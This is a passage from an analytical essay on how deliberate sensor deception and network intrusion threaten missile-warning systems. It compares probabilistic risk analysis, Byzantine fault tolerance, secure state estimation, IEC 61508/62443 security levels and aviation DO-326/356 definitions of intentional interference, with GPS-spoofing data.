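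The natural part stays fairly steady from year to year, but the deliberate part can jump. Ladkin describes the stages a weakness passes through. The chance of harm stays at its natural level while nobody knows about the weakness, and also while people know about it but have no method for triggering it. Once somebody works out a method, the chance rises enormously, and the inventor can sell the method or give it away. The equipment may be identical throughout, so ten quiet years are poor evidence about the eleventh. An opponent may also learn by trying. During the false alarm of June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, a response that an outsider might be able to observe.

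An attacker can also raise the success rate by waiting. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some level. If that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 each day, its average is 0.5. An attacker who waits for a day above 0.9 will succeed 95% of the time and will wait about ten days on average. Similarly, someone who knew which alignments of sun, cloud and satellite could cause a false alarm like the one in 1983 could have waited for such an alignment to attack.

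The two parts are also hard to separate in the records. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of attacks on computer-controlled physical systems, describes attacks that deceive a sensor through the physical world, without breaking into the system, and that often look the same as environmental anomalies. A centre that records such an attack as a natural event will overestimate *p* and underestimate *a*, and its engineers may then focus on the wrong term.

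### Lying components and truthful sensors

Computer scientists have long had a model of faults that includes malice. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals, some of them traitors, who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. The American Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command partly funded the work. In the problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a computer, the commander stands for whatever supplies an input, such as a radar, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it.

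Three generals cannot reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant claims that the order was "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority, so one traitor can no longer make the loyal lieutenants disagree. In general, tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit because a lieutenant can no longer misreport an order.

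NORAD's faulty chip in 1980 caused trouble of this kind, because different command posts received different numbers from one source. The methods of Lamport and colleagues would also help against an intruder who had taken over one computer in a warning network, but they do not make the input true. Their paper uses missile defence radars as an example and states that a solution can only ensure that every processor uses the same input value. A radar deceived by a false echo is still "loyal" in the model's sense, since it passes on what it measured, so the second condition obliges every processor to accept the false echo. A signature on the message proves which radar sent it, but not that the object it reported was real.

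Secure state estimation also compares sensors with a physical model. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) assumes a system whose state, such as an object's position and speed, changes over time according to known linear equations. Several sensors measure aspects of that state, and an attacker controls some of them and can make them report any value. The paper sets no limit on the size of the false readings and assigns them no probability, because an opponent's interference need not be bounded or random, as control engineers normally assume disturbances are. It limits only the number of compromised sensors and assumes that the attacker controls the same ones throughout. Its best method searches for the smallest set of compromised sensors that would explain all the readings, but is slow to compute for large systems.

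If *q* sensors give false readings, the method always recovers the true state as long as any two different states would produce different readings in more than 2*q* sensors. If two states differed in only 2*q* sensors, false readings from *q* of them could make the full set of readings fit both states equally well. The number of sensors giving false readings must therefore always be less than half the total. Five sensors can tolerate two false readings and three can tolerate one. Two sensors can tolerate none, because a disagreement shows that one reading is false but not which. Voting has the same limit, because a vote that withstands *q* defeated sensors in both directions needs at least 2*q* + 1 sensors.

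Later work explores what remains possible beyond the limit. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) covers cases in which the readings leave a finite list of plausible states instead of one. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims exact recovery, "under proper conditions", even when an attacker controls more than half the sensors. This claim is consistent with the limit if those conditions exclude some of the attacks that Fawzi and colleagues allow. Their limit applies to guarantees against every attack on a given number of sensors, and an opponent would look for any attacks that the conditions exclude.

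Missile warning relies on few sensors. While a missile's engines burn, two infrared satellites may be watching it with no radar in range, and two sensors are too few to tolerate a false report from either. Adding a radar makes three, which can tolerate at most one false report. Suppose an opponent lights a fire that resembles a rocket plume. Both satellites measure the heat correctly and report a launch, while the radar finds nothing on the expected path. A method that looks for the smallest set of faulty sensors that would explain these readings would discard the radar, the only sensor that had the right answer.

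Adding a matching radar echo removes even that disagreement. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call the equivalent attack on pedestrian counters the dangerous one. The attacker invents a consistent crowd and alters each count to match it, so a detector that looks only for statistical irregularities finds none. A real object made to be misread is even harder to guard against. If the opponent launches an unarmed rocket, every sensor reads correctly and secure estimation will recover the rocket's path exactly. The mistake comes in deciding what the rocket is, which the equations do not cover.

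Physical laws limit what an opponent can fake. The Melbourne team added the rule that pedestrians do not appear or vanish at a street junction, apart from known entrances and exits. They then let an attacker with full knowledge of the system optimise against it. The rule reduced the worst damage to the estimated flow by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when the attacker controlled a third of them. A missile warning centre could similarly reject any track that no rocket could fly, so an opponent would have to invent one that a rocket could.

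### Can anyone put a probability on an attacker?

The formula *a* × *s* assumes that somebody can estimate *a* and *s*. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended that assumption in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010) for the kind of analysis used by the US Department of Homeland Security, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between judging an attacker and judging a natural hazard or a machine.

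Brown and Cox argue that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is ready for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and so chooses the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker responded to it. An attacker who trusts the defender's experts might instead choose whichever attack they rank first, in which case even a random ranking would correctly predict the attack.

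Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because an attacker can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, a successful attack on either of two targets kills a million people. Both sides initially believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either target. A standard analysis predicts attack B and recommends protecting that target heavily. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work, and will then switch to A if B looks hopeless. Applying Brown and Cox's arithmetic to three assumptions about this research gives the following expected deaths.

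| Defence | Attacker learns nothing useful | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether A and B would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Protect B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B is best if the attacker learns nothing. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out does better to protect both, because the worst result is then 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case is called robust optimisation, and Brown and Cox recommend it over a single guess at the attacker's probabilities.

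Records of past attacks can also mislead. In one invented record, attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B 11%, which makes A look like the greater danger. But elite teams made nearly all the A attacks, and ordinary teams made nearly all the B attacks. Elite teams succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary teams succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B, so B was the easier attack for both. A defender who did not know which teams made the attacks would protect the wrong target.

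Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show whether the alternative would work at full scale. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their reply is logically sound, but it refutes only the claim that an attacker is no different from an earthquake. It does not show that every estimate of an attacker is useless. In their own example the standard analysis gives the right answer when the attacker's research changes little, and they accept that the usefulness of probabilistic analysis depends on how people do it. Their preferred method also uses probabilities, the 30% and the 60%, and someone still has to decide which assumptions about the attacker belong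 in the table. Ezell and colleagues can fairly point out that a defender with a limited budget has to rank dangers somehow, but they do not show that their ranking still holds after the attacker has reacted to it.

Ladkin would stop using the probability of attack altogether. He argues that whether anyone is motivated and skilled enough to attack is a social matter that no engineering method can estimate. His example is an intruder who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do damage. Ladkin would instead rate a weakness by how few obstacles remain before someone can use it and how much harm would follow. Security standards that rate attackers by capability also avoid predicting how often they will attack. Such ratings rest on things engineers can examine in the equipment, but they are less help in choosing between two weaknesses with the same rating.

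Game theory offers a third approach, in which the defender plans for an opponent who sees the defence and responds to it. Suppose a regional warning centre acts on a report from either type of sensor but has only enough analysts to examine one of the two feeds closely at a time. For illustration, a false infrared picture gets through 80% of the time if nobody examines it and 20% if somebody does. For a false radar picture, the figures are 40% and 10%. If the analysts always watch the infrared feed, the opponent will attack the radar and succeed 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the analysts choose at random, watching the infrared feed with probability *c*.

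success against infrared = 0.8 − 0.6*c*

success against radar = 0.1 + 0.3*c*

When *c* is 7/9, the opponent succeeds one time in three whichever sensor they choose, so the analysts don't need to estimate which attack is more likely. Neither a careless opponent nor one who has read the plan can do better. The opponent can learn only the odds from the plan, not which feed the analysts are watching.

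This guarantee is only as reliable as the four success rates in the example. The one-in-three bound does not apply to an opponent with a technique that the centre has never imagined. The theory is also harder to apply to real equipment. Fawzi and colleagues mention an earlier analysis that treated a jammer and a controller as players in such a game, and note that its results covered only systems described by a single variable.

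None of these approaches supplies *a* for missile warning, where the historical record contains no confirmed attempts. The success rate *s* is easier to measure, because engineers can try a specified technique against a specified sensor and count the results. A warning agency could therefore assume that an attempt will happen and set a limit on *s* for each technique on a list. To write the list, it would still have to judge what opponents are likely to try.

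## How do security standards describe an attacker?

Security engineers usually describe the attacker a system must withstand and choose protective measures to match, without estimating how often attacks will happen. Two short clauses in IEC 61508 refer safety engineers to this work.

### The hand-off from safety to security

In the 2010 edition, clause 7.4.2.3 requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse it. In IEC standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so engineers must look for hazards caused by malicious action but may skip the detailed analysis. Clause 7.5.2.2 recommends a vulnerability analysis as the basis for security requirements. Notes to both clauses refer engineers to IEC 62443,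 a series on the security of industrial control systems.

In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Ladkin concludes that the passages on security in IEC 61508 require no specific protective action. Part 2, on hardware, does not mention security. Part 3, on software, requires only that a component's safety manual describe any security measures its developers have taken. Ladkin compares this with weaknesses that the British research institute Chatham House found at nuclear power plants, such as phones charging from control room computers and unchanged factory passwords. He argues that neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, would eliminate any of them.

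Ladkin leaves the detailed proof to the reader, and it is easier for IEC 61508 than for IEC 61511. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires ("shall") a security risk assessment and a design with the "necessary resilience" against the risks found. A plant that did both properly would probably change its factory-set passwords. Ladkin complains more specifically that IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access.

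A note to clause 7.4.2.3 recommends that engineers consider whether triggering a safety function needlessly would create a new hazard. A false alarm at a missile warning centre is such a hazard.

The IEC has not yet published the third edition. Its catalogue lists voting on Part 1 as due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition's scope limits binding requirements on malicious action to the hazard and risk analysis and still refers readers elsewhere for the rest, which makes explicit the limit that Ladkin criticised.

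The wording has changed during drafting. In the draft circulated for a vote in February 2025, the scope said that if an assessment found a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, it was "essential that measures be taken" throughout the system's life. The scope in the catalogue entry omits that sentence, possibly because IEC drafting rules do not allow requirements in a scope clause. The catalogue entry also refers to a "security risk" where the draft had "cybersecurity risk". The broader phrase could include a false radar echo, but the standards referenced are still IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which are about protecting computers and data.

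The IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) gives guidance on using the two series together. It separates a safety domain, where engineers follow IEC 61508, from a security domain, where they follow IEC 62443. It also defines a "security environment", an area where all relevant countermeasures "are in place and effective". A safety engineer who works inside that area can calculate failure rates as if no attacker existed, but the results are reliable only if the countermeasures are in fact effective.

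### Zones, requirements and levels in IEC 62443

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the IEC develop IEC 62443 together. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, a guide from an industry alliance within the ISA, explains how the standard's parts fit together. The owner of a system first divides it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, connected by communication channels called conduits. This division limits how far an intruder can get after breaking into one part. Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), requires the owner to assess the risk to each zone and conduit and set a target security level for each.

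Seven foundational requirements organise the protective measures. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), Part 3-3 of the series, breaks them down into 51 system requirements.

| Foundational requirement | System requirements | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | 13 | Check that people, devices and programs are what they claim to be |
| Use control | 12 | Limit and record what each of them can do |
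| System integrity | 9 | Detect changes to messages, software and stored data |
| Data confidentiality | 3 | Keep information from outsiders |
| Restricted data flow | 4 | Separate parts of the network and control traffic between them |
| Timely response to events | 2 | Monitor the system and keep usable records |
| Resource availability | 8 | Keep the system running during overload, attack or loss of power |

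The security level (SL), which runs from 1 to 4, determines which of these requirements apply and how strictly. The IEC defines each level by the attacker that the system should resist.

| SL | Violation to resist | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
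| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

An owner can set a different level for each of the seven foundational requirements. A warning centre might want level 4 for integrity but accept level 2 for the confidentiality of data it shares with allies. There are three types of level. The target level is what the owner wants, the capability level is what a product can provide when correctly installed, and the achieved level is what the finished system provides. If the target for a link is 4 and the best available product offers 3, the owner has to add other protection, such as guards at the relay stations.

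Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* equates level 4 with a nation state and level 3 with hacktivists and terrorists. This is a manufacturer's interpretation, but it suggests that a missile warning network should aim for level 4, because its likely opponents are states.

Unlike the SILs of IEC 61508, the levels do not correspond to failure rates. The maximum failure rate allowed for a SIL 3 function is a tenth of that for a SIL 2 function, but no such ratio exists between SL 2 and SL 3, and running the system for longer would not reveal one. Likelihood can still matter when owners choose a target level. Part 3-2 lets them choose the method of risk assessment, and its worked examples use a risk matrix, which combines the likelihood of an event with its consequences. IEC 61511 also requires plant owners to consider the likelihood of security events. An owner who does not want to estimate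 likelihood can instead base the target on the strongest attacker they consider worth resisting.

The four attributes rise together in the table, but they don't always do so in real attackers. Ladkin's quarrelsome intruder has strong motivation and few resources. A disgruntled radar technician would have expert skills, legitimate access and no money. An owner has to assign each attacker a single level, and the safe choice is the one that matches the attacker's strongest attribute.

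### Threat scenarios in aviation

RTCA, which published DO-178C, also publishes DO-326B and DO-356A. DO-326B describes the process for showing that an attack on an aircraft's electronics will not make the aircraft unsafe, and DO-356A describes the methods. Both concern intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI), the class of hostile acts that aviation security standards cover, such as tampering with software or data.

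Analysts begin by listing what they must protect and where outsiders could connect to it. They then identify threat conditions, which are the security counterpart of failure conditions. A threat condition is an unsafe effect on the aircraft that a hostile act helps to cause. Analysts grade its severity on the same scale they use for accidental failures, from no safety effect to catastrophic.

Next they write threat scenarios, each tracing a path from an attacker, through an entry point and past any protection, to a threat condition. For example, an attacker infects a mechanic's laptop, the mechanic connects it to the aircraft to load new software, and a flight control computer accepts an altered program. The threat condition is loss of control, which is catastrophic.

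The analysts assign each scenario a level of threat, from very high to extremely low, based on how feasible they judge it to be given the attacker's means and access and the protections in place. The worse the threat condition, the lower the level must be, and a catastrophic condition is acceptable only if the level is extremely low. If the level is too high, designers add a security measure and the analysts grade the scenario again. In the laptop example, the computer could reject any software without a valid digital signature from the manufacturer, so the attacker would also have to steal the signing key.

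DO-356A also sets security assurance levels (SALs), from 0 to 3, that specify how rigorously developers must build and check each security measure. A measure's level depends largely on the severity of the threat condition it addresses. The checking includes refutation, in which testers try to defeat the measure. Most DO-178C tests confirm that software meets its requirements, whereas refutation examines the worst case by searching for inputs that the designers did not expect.

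Failure probability therefore has a different replacement in each security standard.

| Standard | What engineers grade | Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Chance that a safety function fails | SIL 1 to 4, each ten times stricter | Hardware failure rates and prescribed design techniques |
| IEC 62443 | Attacker that a zone or conduit resists | SL 1 to 4, with no fixed ratio | Installed measures compared with the requirements for the level |
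| FAA safety rules with DO-178C | Chance of a failure condition per flight hour | Probability for hardware, DAL A to E for software | Calculation for hardware, a controlled process for software |
| DO-326B with DO-356A | How feasible a threat scenario remains | Very high to extremely low, with SAL 0 to 3 for measures | Analysis of attack paths and attempts to defeat the measures |

### A false track on the data link

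Suppose a distant radar sends its tracks to a warning centre through a relay station. An intruder takes control of a computer at the station and inserts a message reporting five missiles that the radar has not detected.

Ordinary safety engineering gives little protection against a deliberate attacker. A 32-bit check value lets through only about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted messages, but it does not stop a forger who can calculate it. The same is true of the check values that NORAD adopted after the 1980 alarms. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, acknowledges this limit in a specification for safety messages. The specification contains no measures against malicious attacks, and compliance tests assume that the underlying system is already secure.

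Under IEC 62443, the agency would treat the radar site and the warning centre as separate zones and the line between them as a conduit. It would set a target of level 4 for the conduit and apply the matching requirements in Part 3-3. One of these requires cryptographic protection of message integrity at levels 3 and 4. The radar and the centre could, for instance, share a secret key and use it to calculate a 128-bit tag for each message. Without the key, the intruder can only guess the tag, and a single guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10^38 of being right.

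In the formula for expected false alarms, this measure cuts *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to almost nothing for this technique. The agency then doesn't need to estimate *a*, the number of attempts, because even a million forgeries a year would be harmless.

An intruder could still get past the tag by recording a genuine message from a foreign missile test and sending it again a month later, because the message really did come from the radar. Time stamps and message numbers inside the protected part of the message reveal the copy. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, similarly replayed recordings of normal readings while the machines failed. The plant had no connection to the internet, and Ladkin repeats the usual account that the malware arrived on a USB stick. Keeping a warning network off the internet is therefore not enough on its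 own.

The intruder might also steal the key or take over the radar's own computer, and so give the false track the correct tag. Stopping the intruder then depends on the requirements for user accounts, malicious software and unauthorised changes to programs. The strength of these requirements is much harder to express as a number than the strength of a tag, so the available evidence is the security level and the results of attempted break-ins. An analyst using the aviation method would write each route as a separate threat scenario and grade it.

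Protection can also cause missed detections. If an expired key leads the centre to discard every message from a radar, it loses that radar's warnings. According to ISAGCA, Part 3-3 requires designers to keep security measures from harming essential functions unless a risk assessment supports an exception. A warning centre could meet that requirement by displaying an unverified track, clearly marked, and telephoning the radar site. In a crisis, the call would use up some of the few minutes available.

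These measures matter more in missile warning than in most plants because network intrusion can bypass dual phenomenology. An intruder who reaches the computer that merges satellite and radar reports does not need to deceive either sensor, and the faulty chip of June 1980 bypassed both sensors by accident.

Neither IEC 62443 nor DO-326B binds a missile warning centre. American military networks normally follow NIST SP 800-53, a government catalogue of security controls that covers much of the same ground. However, industrial certification is moving closer to national security requirements. Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026) describes a scheme intended to help manufacturers get products onto a list for US national security systems, with the National Security Agency's requirements in mind.

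### A false scene through the sensor

If the opponent sends an imitation echo into the radar's antenna instead of attacking the network, the radar measures the echo, creates a track, attaches a correct tag and sends the message over the approved line. The measures that stopped the false message have little or no effect against this echo.

| Requirement in Part 3-3 | False track inserted on the link | False echo received by the antenna |
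|---|---|---|
| Device identification and authentication | Exposes a sender that is not the radar | Passes, because the radar sent the report |
| Communication integrity | Exposes a forged or altered message | Passes, because nobody altered the message |
| Session integrity and time stamps | Help to expose an old message sent again | Pass, because the report is new |
| Zone boundary protection | Can block traffic from an unapproved source | Passes, because the report uses the approved line |
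| Continuous monitoring | May reveal the intruder | Finds no intruder on the network |
| Input validation | Rejects badly formed or impossible values | Rejects a track only if its values are impossible |

Input validation is the only one of the six that has any chance of detecting the false scene. Part 3-3 requires a system to check the content of important inputs as well as their form. An engineer could interpret "content" broadly and reject any track that no rocket could fly. But the requirement is mainly meant to catch errors such as values outside the permitted range, and an opponent who understands missiles would choose a believable path.

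An agency could try to extend IEC 62443 by treating the sky in front of the antenna as a conduit. It would then have to authenticate whatever arrives there, but a missile's exhaust and the echo from a warhead carry no credentials like the secret key a computer can hold. A radar can vary its pulses to make a false echo harder to produce, but Part 3-3 does not cover this aspect of radar design. An infrared satellite cannot do this because it only receives.

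IEC TR 63069 takes its definition of an attack from IEC 62443, which describes a deliberate attempt by an "intelligent threat" to evade security services and "violate the security policy of a system". A false echo has an intelligent source, but it evades no security service, because none examines radio waves, and it violates no policy unless somebody has written one about who may transmit towards the radar. The definition of access is looser and includes any means to "otherwise interact" with a system in order to use its resources. An analyst could argue that a false echo uses the radar's receiver and the operators' attention, but an auditor could just as reasonably reject that argument.

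Levels 3 and 4 on the scale of attackers refer to skills specific to industrial control systems. Someone who imitates a missile's echo needs to know about radar waveforms and flight paths, and may know nothing about networks. A zone that meets level 4 has therefore not been tested against this expertise, even though the same state might employ both kinds of expert.

A careful team might still list the false echo as a threat. In the process ISAGCA describes, product developers map data flows and the places where trusted data meets untrusted data, and they could mark the antenna as such a place. Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508 is also broad enough to cover a false echo, which is a malevolent action and, for a warning radar, a foreseeable one. After recording the hazard as required, the safety team turns to IEC 62443, but the security team finds that none of the standard's 51 system requirements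 deals with a false scene. The hazard can therefore be documented at every stage without anyone being responsible for a measure against it.

The process industry has one requirement that comes close to addressing deception. Where a plant's safety requirements call for it, IEC 61511 requires engineers to document how they ensure the correctness of "field data", the measurements from sensors, for example by comparing two sensors. This is meant to detect faults, but the comparison would also reveal an opponent who deceived only one of the sensors.

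Factory safety has a closer precedent. Many machines have a sensor that stops them when somebody opens a guard, and workers in a hurry sometimes fool it by taping a spare magnet in place. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification on security threats to machine controls, covers intentional malicious actions but leaves out physical bypasses of this sort. ISO 14119, a safety standard for guard switches, covers them. One of its measures is a coded sensor that responds only to its matching part, so a spare magnet no longer works. Safety engineers have thus written requirements against deliberately deceiving a sensor, for an opponent who uses objects already in the workshop. This coding depends on the designer supplying both the sensor and the object it detects, and a missile warning agency does not build the missiles it watches for.

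## Does spoofing a sensor count as an attack under aviation security rules?

The designer of a machine guard can give the guard and its sensor matching codes, but an aircraft has to accept signals from satellites, ground stations and other aircraft outside its manufacturer's control. Aviation engineers have therefore had to decide whether a false signal counts as an attack. Under DO-326B and DO-356A, that depends on the definition of intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI).

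### How the definition changed

RTCA published the first DO-326 in December 2010 and described its subject as "the information security threat to aircraft safety". *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (DO-326A), the revised edition of August 2014, defines IUEI as "human-initiated actions with the potential to affect the aircraft" through unauthorised access, use, disruption, modification and similar interference with electronic information or aircraft system interfaces. The definition includes the effects of malware and "the logical effects of external systems on aircraft systems", but excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming". The wording on jamming dates from this edition.

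The companion volume, RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2014), appeared the following month and added "forged data" to the list of dangers. Both volumes excluded communication, navigation and surveillance services that national agencies manage, and gave GPS as an example. When RTCA revised the companion volume in 2018, it kept forged data and changed the exclusion.

| Document | Date | Included | Left out |
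|---|---|---|---|
| DO-326A | August 2014 | Malware, logical effects of external systems | Physical attacks, electromagnetic jamming, services such as GPS |
| DO-356 | September 2014 | Malware, forged data, access by other systems | Physical attacks, services such as GPS |
| DO-356A | June 2018 | Malware, forged data, effects of external systems | Physical attacks, "electromagnetic disturbance" |

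Jamming usually means drowning out a signal with noise. Disturbance is broader, and in the IEC's vocabulary for electrical engineers it covers any electromagnetic phenomenon that may degrade equipment performance, including an unwanted signal. A spoofed radio signal is both forged data and an unwanted signal, and the 2018 definition has no rule for choosing between the two.

The exception probably exists because other rules already deal with electromagnetic energy. The FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), require aircraft electronics to withstand lightning and strong radio fields. The tests for this show whether equipment keeps working in a strong field, but not whether it accepts a false signal, which doesn't have to be stronger than the real one.

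### What binds a manufacturer

In 2020, EASA published CS 25.1319, a certification rule that requires large aeroplanes to be protected against intentional unauthorised electronic interaction (IUEI) (Blecken, Hintze and God, 2024). EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) sets out one acceptable way to comply. Manufacturers assess their systems against any potential IUEI that could make the aircraft unsafe, and judge each risk by how severe the effect would be and how difficult the attack would be to carry out. When something goes wrong in service, they should also consider whether an IUEI caused it. A missile warning centre could do the same when investigating a false alarm.

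AMC 20-42 does not define IUEI. EASA refers readers to a glossary from EUROCAE, the European body that develops these standards jointly with RTCA and publishes them under its own numbers. AMC 20-42 also still recognised DO-326A in July 2026, although DO-326B had appeared in October 2024, according to Papageorgiou (2026), in *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. A European manufacturer can therefore find an exception for jamming in one recognised document and an exception for disturbance in another.

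The newer edition is unlikely to settle the matter. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), the European counterpart of DO-326B, lists its main changes as a better explanation of the security process and more guidance on assessing aircraft modifications, with an accompanying questionnaire. The list does not mention the definition.

In the United States, the FAA has set security requirements aircraft by aircraft, through special conditions. In 2024 it proposed a general rule, with a section 25.1319 to match the European one and similar provisions for engines and propellers. In June 2025 the FAA's target date for the rule was January 2026, according to minutes of the joint committee that writes these standards (RTCA, 2025). By September the target was March (RTCA, 2025), and the December minutes record a plan for the rule to go live late in the first quarter of 2026,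 after a government shutdown (RTCA, 2026). Like the European rule, the proposed rule covers protection against IUEI, so it would leave the same uncertainty about spoofing.

RTCA and EUROCAE tried to clear up such questions in a separate report, issued in July 2026 as RR-003 and ER-042. *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026) answers questions from industry about DO-326B and DO-356A and includes longer discussion papers on difficult passages. EUROCAE says the answers "do not affect compliance", so even a clear statement in the report that spoofing is an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction (IUEI) would not require anyone to protect against it.

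### Four test cases

The argument for treating a deception as an IUEI weakens as the deception looks less like a message and more like an object.

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, each of which also broadcasts data about its orbit and clock. Anyone who imitates those broadcasts supplies forged data and uses the receiver without permission, which favours counting GPS spoofing as an attack. On the opposing reading, the imitation is an electromagnetic disturbance, and RTCA's 2014 scope excludes GPS altogether. An imitator could also shift the position by changing only the arrival times, without forging any data.

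The inclusive reading has more official support, although most of it comes from remarks at meetings. When the joint committee discussed how systems handle spoofed data in October 2024, Stefan Schwindt of GE Aerospace said that spoofing manipulates the content of data because it introduces incorrect information (RTCA, 2024). Two months later, while the committee was drafting what became ER-042, an FAA participant classed spoofing as a cyber issue. EASA's position was that manufacturers would have to handle spoofing, while jamming was a matter for national governments (RTCA, 2025). The 2014 scope need not contradict this. Matthieu Willm of Dassault Aviation said that aircraft makers cannot stop anyone from spoofing GPS but can protect themselves as users of it. On that view, RTCA excused them from securing the satellites but left them responsible for what their receivers accept.

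A transmitter can replay a radar echo by recording the radar's pulse and sending it back later. An analyst could call this a logical effect of an external system, because the radar's software calculates a false track. But an echo carries no message to forge, and military engineers commonly call the technique "deception jamming", so the 2014 exception fits it almost by name. Airliners have a similar vulnerability in the radio altimeter, which measures height from an echo off the ground. The regulators' remarks concerned satellite navigation, and the published definitions favour excluding replayed echoes.

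An analyst would have to argue that somebody has modified electronic information to count a lamp or fire that imitates a rocket plume as an attack on an infrared sensor, since the sensor turns heat into data. The argument is weak because the sensor converts the heat correctly. Infrared light is electromagnetic radiation, so a strict reader could exclude the lamp as a disturbance, and the fire as a physical act that involves no electronics. The only support in official text for the inclusive reading is the broad phrase about external systems.

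A balloon released as a decoy transmits nothing and forges nothing, and whoever releases it needs no access to any system. The words "electronic interaction" exclude it. Only the widest reading of "effects of external systems" would include it, and that reading would also have to include a weather balloon released to confuse a radar.

Missile warning sensors are most exposed to the three kinds of deception with the weakest claim to count as attacks under aviation security rules. Satellite navigation still provides the best evidence of how regulators respond once false signals occur in practice.

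### From "not our problem" to a probability of one

Writing in Inside GNSS in about 2018, Gerhard Berz of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, described the earlier civil position on satellite-navigation spoofing as "it is not our problem". The position was that spoofing was an advanced military capability, and that if it happened the armed forces would deal with it and the authorities would close the airspace. FAA slides from October 2015 seemed to support this view, listing "No known event" of coordinated spoofing against approved civil aviation equipment (FAA, 2015).

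Berz thought the record was a poor guide, because it is hard to tell whether an odd reading came from a fault or an attack. He proposed replacing the probability of an attack in the risk assessment with its feasibility. If an attack is easy and its effects are severe, somebody will eventually try it, so engineers should set its probability to one and work on making it less likely to succeed. This resembles the DO-326B method of grading threat scenarios by how feasible they remain.

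Berz was less successful as a forecaster. He expected minimal risk of collateral damage to aviation from spoofing aimed at others, because spoofing normally works against a single target. But intentional interference began to rise rapidly in late 2023, and civil aircraft in and near conflict zones flew through signals that did not appear to target them, according to ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency. Berz did foresee that false data might lock up a receiver until somebody reset it.

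GPS interference quickly went from rare to routine. Between June 2022 and June 2023, before the surge, 209 airlines recorded about 150,000 losses of GPS in about 5 million flights, according to FAA's *GPS Interference* (2024). That is about three per 100 flights, and it counts lost signals rather than false ones. Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which had 950 participants. CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, reports thousands of jamming and spoofing events a day worldwide in *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026).

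This interference counts as "intentional" even if the aircraft is not the target, because the 2014 definition requires only a human-initiated action with the potential to affect the aircraft. Whether it is "unauthorized" is harder to decide, since an army that transmits false signals over its own territory presumably has its government's permission. In ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Resilience in a Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, European governments called the interference "harmful and unlawful", which supports treating it as unauthorized whoever sends it.

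### False warnings in the cockpit

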